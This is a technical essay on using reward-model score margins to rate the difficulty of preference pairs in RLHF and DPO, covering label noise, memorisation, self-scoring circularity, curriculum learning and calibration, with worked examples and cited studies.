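# Reward-model score margins as a measure of sample difficulty, and the problem of a model judging its own training data

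## Reward models, score margins and what makes a preference pair difficult

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

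Researchers now also use the gap between two scores to measure how difficult a preference pair is. They often call a pair easy if a reward model scores its answers 6.1 and 1.0, and difficult if the scores are 3.2 and 3.1. They use these ratings to decide which pairs to train on, in what order, and which labels to distrust. The scores often come from the same model that is learning from the pairs, which raises the question of how well a model can rate its own training data.

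### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. In RLHF the label comes from a person. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) it comes from a language model, an approach that goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources of labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They showed a language model both answers and recorded the probabilities it gave to the replies "1" and "2", for example 0.6 and 0.4. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, they did this twice per pair with the order swapped and averaged the results. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, against 73% for RLHF, a difference that was not statistically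 significant. AI labels can evidently be good enough to train on, but any errors the labelling model makes end up in the training data.

To get from comparisons to scores, the standard reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 at

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

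where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Training then works backwards from the labels. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. They run both answers through it and adjust the parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

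−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

averaged over all pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for a linear scoring layer on fixed features this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt also leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is therefore meaningful, but a score of 7 for an answer about cooking and 4 for an answer about tax law doesn't show which answer is better.

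### Signed margin, reward distance and implicit reward

The signed margin of a pair is the score of the labelled-better answer minus the score of the other. It is negative when the model disagrees with the label. The reward distance is the absolute difference between the two scores, which ignores the label. Putting some values through the formulas gives:

| Signed margin | Probability that the labelled-better answer wins | Reward distance | Loss |
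|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.05 |

Margins of 3 and −3 have the same reward distance, so a researcher who sorts by distance would call both pairs easy. Yet in one case the model confirms the label and in the other it contradicts the label with equal confidence. (Training on a pair also tends to push up that pair's own margin, a complication for the theory below.)

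A margin of 3 means that 95 judges in 100 would pick the same answer if a single hidden score drives their choices and the model has learned that score well, but neither condition is safe to assume. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

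Some scores come from a model that nobody built as a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RLHF tries to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. For any reward function r this problem has a known best solution, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is

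π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with π₀ for the reference model and Z(x) for a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two answers to that prompt. The remaining term, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on that loss.

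Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the better answer 20 times as likely as before and the worse one half as likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.30 and −0.07, the signed margin is 0.37, and the predicted probability is 0.59. Large changes in likelihood can produce small margins, which is one reason to rescale implicit margins before comparing them with those of an ordinary reward model.

### Three things called difficulty

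Researchers call a pair difficult for at least three different reasons, and the reasons call for different treatment.

A preference pair may be difficult because people disagree about which answer is better. Take the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" One answer says in two sentences to blot the stain and dab it with cold water and a little washing-up liquid. The other gives the same advice in eight numbered steps, with a paragraph on wool. Some readers prefer the short answer and others the long one, so the label depends on who was asked. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements came from matters such as length, format or a vague prompt, and fewer came from outright errors in the answers. The standard reward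 models tested in the paper gave these pairs margins much like those for pairs where people agreed, although margins near zero would better reflect the disagreement.

The label may also be wrong. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about the year the Berlin Wall fell may choose 1991 over the correct answer, 1989. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers) and 48% in SHP, another public dataset. Labels with a 48% error rate would be barely better than coin flips, so the higher estimates probably also count differences of taste as errors.

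In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the signed margin to look for wrong labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. This suggests that some of those labels are wrong, especially since human agreement on this kind of task is poor. They cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

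A pair may also be difficult because the difference between its answers is real but the model isn't capable enough to detect it. Suppose a user asks why a database query is slow, and both answers recommend an index on the same two columns, but one lists them in an order the query cannot use. An experienced engineer would immediately choose the other answer, while a small model may barely distinguish the two. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many difficult pairs are of this kind. They sorted a dataset from easy to difficult and trained models of three sizes on growing portions of it. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest, with 14 billion, on the easiest 81%.

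Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, and training on those pairs still did damage, so most of the original labels were probably correct. But flipping every label fixes the wrong ones and spoils the correct ones, so the test could miss a sizeable minority of errors. They also ran the test on a small dataset with a reputation for careful labelling. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest margins, the retrained reward model improved. Difficult pairs may well be mostly mislabelled in one dataset and mostly correct but hard to learn in another.

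A single margin does not distinguish these cases. A value near zero could reflect either a matter of taste or a case like the database question. A strongly negative value could reflect a wrong label or a confidently mistaken model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) includes this ambiguity in its definitions. Its variant of DPO treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied according to the signed margin, and "tied" covers both pairs whose answers are equally good and pairs where the model does not yet have enough evidence to choose. The paper warns against reading the result as an audit of the dataset.

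### What the ratings are for

One use of a difficulty measure is curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order from easy to difficult. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures in use, including prompt length, how improbable the text is under a model, reward margins and the DPO loss. The paper itself uses the gap between the quality ratings that language models gave the two answers when the datasets were built. In both datasets it examined, about half the pairs had a rating gap below 1, so the treatment of small-gap pairs affects much of the data.

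Many researchers drop preference pairs with small margins. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that if a label reflects the true quality gap plus some random error, the error is most likely to reverse the label when the gap is small, so they keep the pairs with large margins. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead keep the tenth of the data with the smallest implicit margins. They reason that a model is most uncertain at a margin of zero and so has most to learn there. The two rules can conflict. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example of a pair with a large margin on both kinds of score, which counts as high quality under the first rule and low quality under the second.

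I think the disagreement is partly about what a small margin means. Deng and colleagues read it as a sign that the label is unreliable, while Qi and colleagues read it as a sign of something the model has not yet learned.

The same ambiguity affects the choice of what to annotate. Human labels are expensive, and Liu and colleagues connect their collection to active learning, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative observations. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a label for a pair with a margin of 0 carries one bit of information, against about 0.28 bits at a margin of 3. That favours sending the closest pairs to annotators. But if a pair is close because people's tastes differ, the label records only one person's taste. The remaining common use of margins is finding label errors, as Wang and colleagues did with their flipped labels. For that purpose, the sign of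 the margin matters more than its size.

### Who does the scoring

A difficulty rating also depends on which model supplies the scores. An internal scorer is the model being trained, used to rate its own training data. Cho and colleagues' method uses one, recomputing each pair's margin from the current state of the language model during training. A held-out scorer is trained by the same recipe on other pairs. Gao and colleagues split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They did this three times, so every pair received three ratings from models that had not been trained on it. An external scorer is a reward model that someone else has already trained, normally on other data.

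The term "implicit reward" describes how a score is calculated but not which model calculates it. Cho and colleagues take implicit rewards from an internal scorer, and Gao and colleagues take them from held-out scorers. Qi and colleagues typically use a separate model already trained on preferences.

Internal scorers can be circular, because the difficulty rating depends on the training, or on the errors, that it is supposed to guide or check. For instance, a model that has learned to favour long answers will rate pairs as easy when the longer answer won, and will rate the pairs that could correct this bias as doubtful.

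Cho and colleagues acknowledge that early mistakes may reinforce themselves in their method, and that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice, because internal scoring usually did slightly better than external scoring in the most direct experiment so far. That experiment is in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "reward distance".

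## Theory: what a margin measures and how training on a pair distorts it

Reward distance needs no label, so a researcher can compute it for two answers that nobody has compared yet. But ignoring the label can cause problems once there is one. Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps that lower the loss. For a pair with signed margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss weights the gradient by σ(−m), the probability the model currently gives to the answer labelled worse. This weight is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3. Because reward distance ignores the label, a curriculum sorted by it presents both pairs early, and the pair that the model gets confidently wrong receives about twenty times the weight of the other. If that pair's label is a mistake, training begins with some of the most damaging data in the set.

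That pair is difficult by both signed margin and loss. The two measures rank all pairs in the same order, because −log σ(m) always falls as m rises. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar signed measure from image classification, the area under the margin, with other difficulty scores. The area under the margin is the model's confidence in the labelled class minus its highest confidence in any other class, averaged over training. Reward distance and signed margin are the same only when the model never scores the rejected response above the preferred one, as happens when the model's own scores determined the labels.

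Neither measure has a scale that holds across models. In principle a margin of 1 always means a probability of 73%, but the size of the scores also depends on how long training ran and how strongly it penalised large parameters. Deng and colleagues point out that if a model can rank all its training pairs correctly, scaling up all its parameters keeps lowering the loss, so the margins keep growing until training stops. They also omit the constant β when they compute implicit margins, which at β = 0.1 makes the values ten times as large as under the usual definition. A margin of 2 may therefore be exceptional for one model and average for another. To compare models, researchers have to use ranks or normalised values. Deng and colleagues cut off each model's margins at a lower and an upper limit and map that range onto 0 to 1. With limits of −2 and 6, for example, a margin of 2 becomes 0.5.

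Even the ranking of examples by difficulty varies between training runs. Kwok and colleagues trained the same small image classifier 40 times and compared difficulty scores averaged over five runs with scores averaged over five others. Depending on the difficulty score used, the typical example's rank shifted by 3–10% of the dataset, and 5–20% of examples moved between the easier and harder halves of the data. Difficult examples generally varied most. Changing the architecture also shifted the scores of many examples by more than chance would explain.

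### How a training step moves a pair's own margin

Training on a pair changes the margin that is supposed to measure its difficulty. The effect is easiest to derive for a linear reward model, in which the representation φ(x,y) of a prompt and answer is a fixed list of numbers and only the final layer of weights, w, learns. The score is w · φ(x,y). Let d be the representation of the labelled-better answer minus that of the other answer. The signed margin is then

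m = w · d

The gradient of the loss −log σ(m) with respect to w is −σ(−m) d, so a step of size η replaces w with w + η σ(−m) d. Multiplying by d gives the new margin:

m_new = m + η ‖d‖² σ(−m)

where ‖d‖² is the squared length of d, the squared feature difference. All three factors in the added term are positive (unless the two answers have identical features), so a step on a pair always raises that pair's own margin, whether or not the label is any good.

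The table shows two pairs over three steps, with η‖d‖² set to 1. Judges would split evenly on the uninformative pair, so its label is random. On the mislabelled pair, the model initially prefers the correct answer, which the label rejects.

| Steps on the pair | Uninformative pair: margin | Probability given to the label | Mislabelled pair: margin | Probability given to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
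| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

After three steps the model gives 76% probability to a label chosen by a coin flip, and it would have given the other answer 76% if the coin had landed the other way. The model fits the wrong label in the same way, but faster, because the training update is largest when the model scores the other answer higher. By the second step the margin is positive, so a researcher looking for negative margins would miss the error. Wang and colleagues found negative margins on training pairs, which suggests that real training doesn't fit every wrong label.

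If every pair had the same feature difference, this would do little harm to a ranking. The steps would bring margins closer together (the gap between the two pairs above falls from 1.00 to 0.45) but keep them in order. Feature differences vary, however. An uninformative pair with η‖d‖² of 0.25 reaches a margin of only 0.35 after three steps, compared with 1.17 for the uninformative pair in the table. A scorer trained on both would rate the pair in the table as much easier, even though both labels are coin flips.

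In a full neural network, training also changes the representation, so the formula holds only approximately, for small steps, with d replaced by the gradient of the margin. Averaging over batches reduces the effect of any one pair. A step on pair A also changes the margin of pair B by η (d_A · d_B) σ(−m_A), so training on a near-duplicate of B distorts B's margin almost as much as training on B itself.

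Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, find the same geometry while studying privacy. They want to keep an outsider who knows a prompt and both answers from inferring which answer an annotator chose. They show that reversing a label in DPO changes the gradient along a single axis, which is the same whichever answer the annotator chose. In the linear model that axis is d. The push is σ(−m) d with the original label and −σ(m) d with the reversed one, and since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the difference is d. The margin w · d measures the weights along this same axis, so it reflects any effect the label had on them there.

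### Separating memory from ease

A high margin on a training pair can mean that the pair is easy or that the model has memorised its label. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how the model would have scored the pair without training on it. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score, which *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) sets out, is the difference between two probabilities:

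memorisation = P(model predicts the label | example in training) − P(model predicts the label | example left out)

If one answer in a pair names Paris as the capital of France and the other names Lyon, a reward model might give the label a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.93 without it, a memorisation score of 0.02. For the two answers about red wine on a carpet, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.55. The trained model scores both pairs the same, and only the comparison shows that it learned the first label from the rest of the data and memorised the second. For the mislabelled pair about the Berlin Wall, training on the pair might raise the probability from 0.15 to 0.85, since a model can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising it. A high memorisation score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because, as *APEX* (2026) notes, correct but unusual examples can also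 have high scores.

Privacy researchers use a similar subtraction in membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given record. A high score is weak evidence of membership, because a model also does well on easy records it has never seen. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by training one or more reference models on other data from the same source and subtracting their average score from the score of the model under study. The difference is small for an easy record, which scores high on both, but large for a memorised record, which scores high only on the model that trained on it.

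Watson and colleagues measured how often such an attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. For attacks based on the loss, the subtraction raised this figure from 0.54 to 0.65 on a set of German credit records and from 0.68 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On CIFAR-100, it did not improve on the plain attack's 0.91. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that the subtraction also greatly raises the scores of some unseen records with medium or large losses, which can then be mistaken for training data.

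Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, use the model before fine-tuning as the reference, which saves training another one. But the difference from that reference also includes what the model learned legitimately from other examples. To correct for this, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues measure how often the model scores the labelled answer higher on training pairs, subtract the figure for a base model that never trained on the labels, and then subtract the same gain measured on test pairs. Suppose the base model scores the labelled answer higher 55% of the time on both training and test pairs, and training raises that to 74% on training pairs and 64% on test pairs. Then 9 points of the 19-point gain on training pairs are general learning and 10 are memorization.

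The paper reports that, after a single pass through the data, standard DPO had a memorisation advantage of 9.8 points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on a set of Reddit summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. This is probably the most direct evidence that the effect in the derivation is large enough to matter in practice. The paper's private variant of DPO, which randomly rescales each pair's loss to hide the label, reduced the advantage to below 1 point. At the looser of the variant's two main privacy settings, one 3-billion-parameter model still picked the labelled answer in 63.6% of HH-RLHF test pairs, against 64.8% with standard DPO. A scorer trained this way could in principle rate its own training pairs with little memory of their labels.

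Repeated passes over the same data increase memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked memorisation of news articles over successive passes through a dataset. It rose at every measurement for about 59% of the articles and fell significantly for none. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so it trains them on the data only once in each stage.

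Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the with-and-without comparison to reward models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 random subsets of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. Most pairs scored high whether or not the model had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. Surprisingly, memorisation was strongest for pairs where people had a clear preference. In PRISM, the model's probability for the label rose steadily with the gap between a user's ratings of the two answers if the model had trained on the pair, but hardly changed for unseen pairs except at the extremes.

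The derivation might suggest the opposite, since pairs with high margins get only a weak push. The pattern in PRISM arises partly because the training loss used those ratings. That can't explain the same pattern in Community, where the model never received the ratings directly. Answers that differ clearly may also have larger feature differences, which would make each training step larger.

The score from a model trained without the pair is useful for rating the pair's difficulty. The memorisation score alone would be misleading, because it is near zero both for pairs the model gets right whether or not it trained on them and for pairs it gets wrong either way.

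### Three kinds of circularity

The scorer may have trained on the pair it rates, with the effects described above. A held-out scorer avoids this problem if its training data contained no near-duplicates of the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly split their data by user, because a model that has seen some of a person's choices may have learned that person's tastes. An external scorer avoids the problem only if its training data left out the pair, which is hard to confirm when so many developers train on the same few public datasets. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues could not rule out that some of the released models they started from had already trained on public preference data. An internal scorer avoids the problem if it rates each pair before its first update on that pair, but not when it returns to pairs it has already used.

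A scorer can also misjudge a pair it has never seen, and its errors then determine what the model learns next. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues relied on simple cues, such as length and compliance with the request, more for unseen pairs than for training pairs. They could rank a pair correctly without training on it when the longer answer was preferred, but had to memorise many of the pairs where it was not. In PRISM, the pairs that scored high when included in training and low when left out often had a very brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word.

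Held-out scoring does not remove this second problem and may make it more visible, because dropping the pairs that a held-out scorer rates as difficult also drops many pairs with short winning answers. An external scorer has blind spots too, but it helps to the extent that they differ from the learner's. It is most likely to help with quirks of a particular dataset. For example, the answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some of them. A scorer trained on other data would be less likely to share that preference.

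The last kind of circularity arises when the same scorer selects the data and grades the result. If a reward model that favors long answers picks the training pairs, the language model learns to write long answers, and its grade from that reward model would rise even if users liked the answers less. Held-out or external scoring doesn't remove this circularity if the same reward model both selects and grades. Using a different judge for the final evaluation does, and human evaluators can give an independent grade even to a model that selected all its own data.

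### Selecting on a noisy margin

Choosing the pairs with the largest margins introduces a bias even if the scorer has no blind spots and has never seen the data. Each observed margin is the true margin plus some error, and the largest observed margins tend to have positive errors. Suppose the true margins in a dataset are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. A pair with an observed margin of 3 is 2 above the mean, but on average half of that excess is error, so the pair's expected true margin is 2.

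Deng and colleagues show that random errors in the labeller's judgement shrink the parameters a model learns, and they base their case for large margins on this bias. Take a pair with a true margin of 2, for which the better answer should win 88% of the time. If the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the labeller acts on a margin of 4 or 0, and the better answer wins 98% or 50% of the time. The average, 74%, corresponds to a margin of about 1.05, so a model fitted to these labels learns roughly half the true margin. With very large errors, the labels become random and the best estimate of the margin is zero.

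Selecting large margins counteracts this shrinkage. It leaves out most of the reversed labels. It also favours errors in the direction of the label, which inflates the estimated parameters. Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation can compensate for the shrinkage, but that regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) or early stopping is still necessary. Their argument does not show that the two effects are equal, so selection could correct too little or too much.

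The argument also treats the errors as random noise, independent of the scorer and the pairs. A scorer biased towards length makes errors in a consistent direction, so selecting its largest margins collects pairs where the longer answer was preferred. If the scorer has trained on the pairs, that training also raises their margins, and the selection leans towards pairs the model has already fitted. Averaging over several runs or scorers reduces only the errors they do not share. Selecting the smallest reward distances also introduces bias, because it includes pairs with a substantial true margin that an error cancelled.

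### The case for letting the learner rate its own data

The arguments so far all favour a scorer that is separate from the learner. The main reply is that a curriculum should depend on what is difficult for this particular learner, which only the learner's own state can reveal. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) made this case against curricula fixed in advance by a teacher in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*. They argued that ranking samples by human judgement takes a lot of work, and that what people find easy may not be easy for an algorithm with its own features and limits. They proposed that the learner's progress should set the order, as with a pupil who works at their own pace.

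Kumar and colleagues' method alternates between choosing examples and updating the parameters. It minimises the total loss on the chosen examples minus a fixed bonus, 1/K, for each example included. For given parameters, it therefore includes exactly the examples whose loss is below 1/K. K shrinks by a factor of 1.3 each round, so the threshold rises until all the data is in use. For preference pairs, a threshold of 0.31 would admit margins above 1, and about three rounds later it would admit nearly every pair with a positive margin. The first selection requires a model that has already learned something, so Kumar and colleagues first train the model briefly on all the examples.

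They tested the method on older kinds of model. One task was to predict which DNA sequences bind to a protein. For one of the five proteins, ordinary training had become stuck in a poor solution, and the method reduced test error from 35.4% to 30.8%. Test error for the other four changed by 0.6 percentage points or less.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for preference data. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model could benefit from more of the difficult pairs than a smaller one, so no single ranking with a fixed cut-off suits every learner. A learner-specific rating could also help explain why internal scoring did slightly better than external scoring in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

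But Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* that self-paced learning is prone to overfitting because the training loss alone controls the selection. They propose using outside knowledge to constrain the order of examples, while still letting the learner adjust it. Training on a selected example lowers its loss, which helps keep it selected. The damage is limited in Kumar and colleagues' method because every example eventually enters training, but a researcher who uses the same scores to discard pairs does not have that safeguard.

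A low current loss also doesn't reliably indicate which examples a learner should train on next. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, distinguish an example's loss under the best possible model from its loss under the current one. For linear regression, they prove that learning is faster on examples that are easy for the best model. Among examples that are equally easy for the best model, and with small enough steps, learning is faster on those with a higher current loss. If even the best model fits an example badly, a step towards fitting it leads partly away from the best model. A high current loss on an example that the best model fits well means the learner can still improve on it. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (2018) extends the analysis to a wider class of losses. Self-paced learning selects examples with a low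 current loss, which by this result is the wrong choice among equally difficult examples. The result doesn't hold in general when difficulty varies, so it doesn't refute the method.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, tested several ways of ranking training images by difficulty for image classification. One used a large network trained on other images. Another, which they call self-taught, trained the network normally, ranked the images by its confidence and then retrained the same network from scratch in that order. Both rankings improved learning speed and final accuracy by similar amounts, whereas ranking by the network's current loss during training lowered test accuracy. The self-taught scorer had trained on every image it rated, so contamination evidently doesn't make a ranking useless. The result also suggests that a fully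 trained copy of the learner can supply much of the learner-specific information. A held-out scorer is a copy that hasn't trained on the pair, although it cannot show what the learner has already learned.

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022) combines the two kinds of information by subtracting a held-out model's loss from the learner's current loss and training on the examples with the largest difference. For example, a learner might have a margin of zero, and so a loss of 0.69, on both a coin-flip pair and the pair about the slow database query. If the held-out model also has a loss of 0.69 on the coin flip but 0.20 on the database pair, the differences are 0 and 0.49, and the method picks the database pair. If both models have a high loss of 3.05 on a mislabelled pair, the difference is zero and the method skips it. It would also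 skip a correctly labelled pair on which both models have the same high loss because they share a preference for long answers.

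## Comparing margins with human confidence and an outside judge

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin and colleagues checked reward distance against human confidence. They used OpenAI's summarisation dataset, in which labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post and rated how confident they were in their choice. They took 500 pairs at each of the confidence levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 and scored the summaries with TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, an external scorer that at the time led one category of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Reward distance rose with confidence, and they then used it in place of human ratings of difficulty.

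Two other models did worse as human confidence fell. LLaMA-3.3-70B, the language model that supplied the AI labels, matched the human label less often on low-confidence pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI labels also did worse on them. Lin and colleagues conclude that AI labels are noisier on difficult pairs and that reward models generalise poorly to them. But people who are unsure probably also make more mistakes, which lowers the measured accuracy of any model. If the human label were correct for 65% of low-confidence pairs and the model for 90%, with independent errors, the two would match only 62% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested their AI labeller only on summary pairs with high human confidence, where it matched people 78% of the time, so that figure probably overstates its accuracy on the whole dataset.

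The evidence for the main result is a plot with a trend line and no correlation coefficient. With 2,000 pairs, even a correlation of 0.1 would be more than four standard errors from zero, though it would explain only 1% of the variation in reward distance. The average can rise while many individual pairs remain out of order. Suppose the average distance rises by 1 from each level to the next, and distances within a level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A random pair from level 8 would then have a larger distance than a random pair from level 2 about 98% of the time, but a random pair would have a larger distance than one from the level just below it only about 64% of the time.

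### A problem with the confidence scale

Lin and colleagues treat the ratings as running from 1 for the least certain to 9 for the most certain. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which introduced the dataset, describes a nine-point scale for how confident the labeller was that summary A was better than summary B, "or the converse". *DecipherPref* (2023), which analyses the same data, explains that 1 and 9 both mean that one summary is definitely better. Lee and colleagues likewise counted 1, 2, 8 and 9 as high confidence. On this reading, 5 is the least certain rating, and 2 and 8 express equal certainty in opposite directions.

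Reward distance should then be large at 2, smaller at 4 and 6, and large again at 8. Lin and colleagues report a steady rise instead. They may have converted the ratings to a one-sided scale, but they don't say so. If they used the original ratings, something other than human certainty must explain the trend. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) also treats the scale as one-sided, yet it reports an average rating of 5.01, about what a two-sided scale would give if labellers chose the first and second summaries equally often. Lin and colleagues' validation is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a documented conversion.

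Even with the right conversion, each rating is usually one labeller's impression. On the pairs they shared, labellers agreed 72% of the time. OpenAI's researchers also set a separate confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller to agree with the researchers' own choices 80% of the time. A 7 from one labeller may therefore not mean the same as a 7 from another. The material is also narrow, since about two thirds of the posts are about relationships.

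The same paper has some evidence on difficulty that doesn't depend on the ratings. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when a weaker model's summary was compared with a human-written one. So people seem to agree more when the quality gap is larger, which is the assumption behind using margins.

Lin and colleagues did not run a matching human test of the internal scorer. In an appendix, they do call the model in training "a more accurate evaluator of difficulty", but they base this on a comparison with the external scorer. They used the external scorer to measure the pairs in each stage of two curricula, one sorted by the internal scorer and one built from how the answers were generated. The stages sorted by the internal scorer covered a narrower range of reward distances, so its sorting agrees with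 the external scorer's more closely than a rough grouping does, though an internal scorer that shared the external scorer's mistakes would pass the same test.

### Ten reward models and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues had earlier compared signed margins with an outside judge, GPT-4. They averaged their ten reward models' margins on validation pairs, which the models had not trained on, and sorted the pairs into groups of 500. GPT-4 then chose the better answer in each pair.

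| Average margin of the group | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest | 16.4% |

In the lowest group, GPT-4 rejected the human label about 84% of the time, as the reward models did. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a trend line, and it uses the sign of the margin, which a test of reward distance cannot.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and the average margin is 9.16 in favour of the answer that refuses. In another, the prompt asks for help with a running routine, both answers are short questions about what the user wants, and the margin is 0.003. In a third, the prompt asks how to study for a test, and the margin is −5.86. The ten margins for this pair have a standard deviation of only 0.75, so the models consistently favoured the answer labelled as worse.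 But all ten were trained on the same pairs in a different order, so they could easily share the same mistake.

The GPT-4 check used validation pairs, so it does not show that margins on training pairs are equally reliable. A quarter of training pairs have negative average margins, but a held-out scorer would probably give negative margins to more of them, because training pushes each pair's margin towards its label.

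Indirect evidence suggests that training margins are still informative. Wang and colleagues divided the training set into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two tenths, where margins were around zero, were about 50% accurate, and the rest did much better. The label-flipping result fits this pattern, because reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths turned harmful data into useful data. If training had erased most of the difference between good and bad labels, the lowest tenths would not have stood out so clearly.

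However, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean the validation labels for these analyses, so the flipping result is not independent of GPT-4's preferences. If the reward models and GPT-4 both favour long answers, for example, flipping labels that favour short ones would raise a new model's validation score even where those labels were correct.

GPT-4 is also a poor substitute for human judges when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that language-model judges consistently pick a winner even when human annotators are divided. They also penalised models for refusing unsafe prompts or asking users to clarify vague ones, even when some annotators preferred those responses.

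### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among pairs where it gives its preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer should win 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort pairs into bins by predicted probability, take the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

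ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For example, a model might be 75% accurate on 600 pairs where its average confidence is 90%, and 58% accurate on 400 pairs where its average confidence is 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.10.

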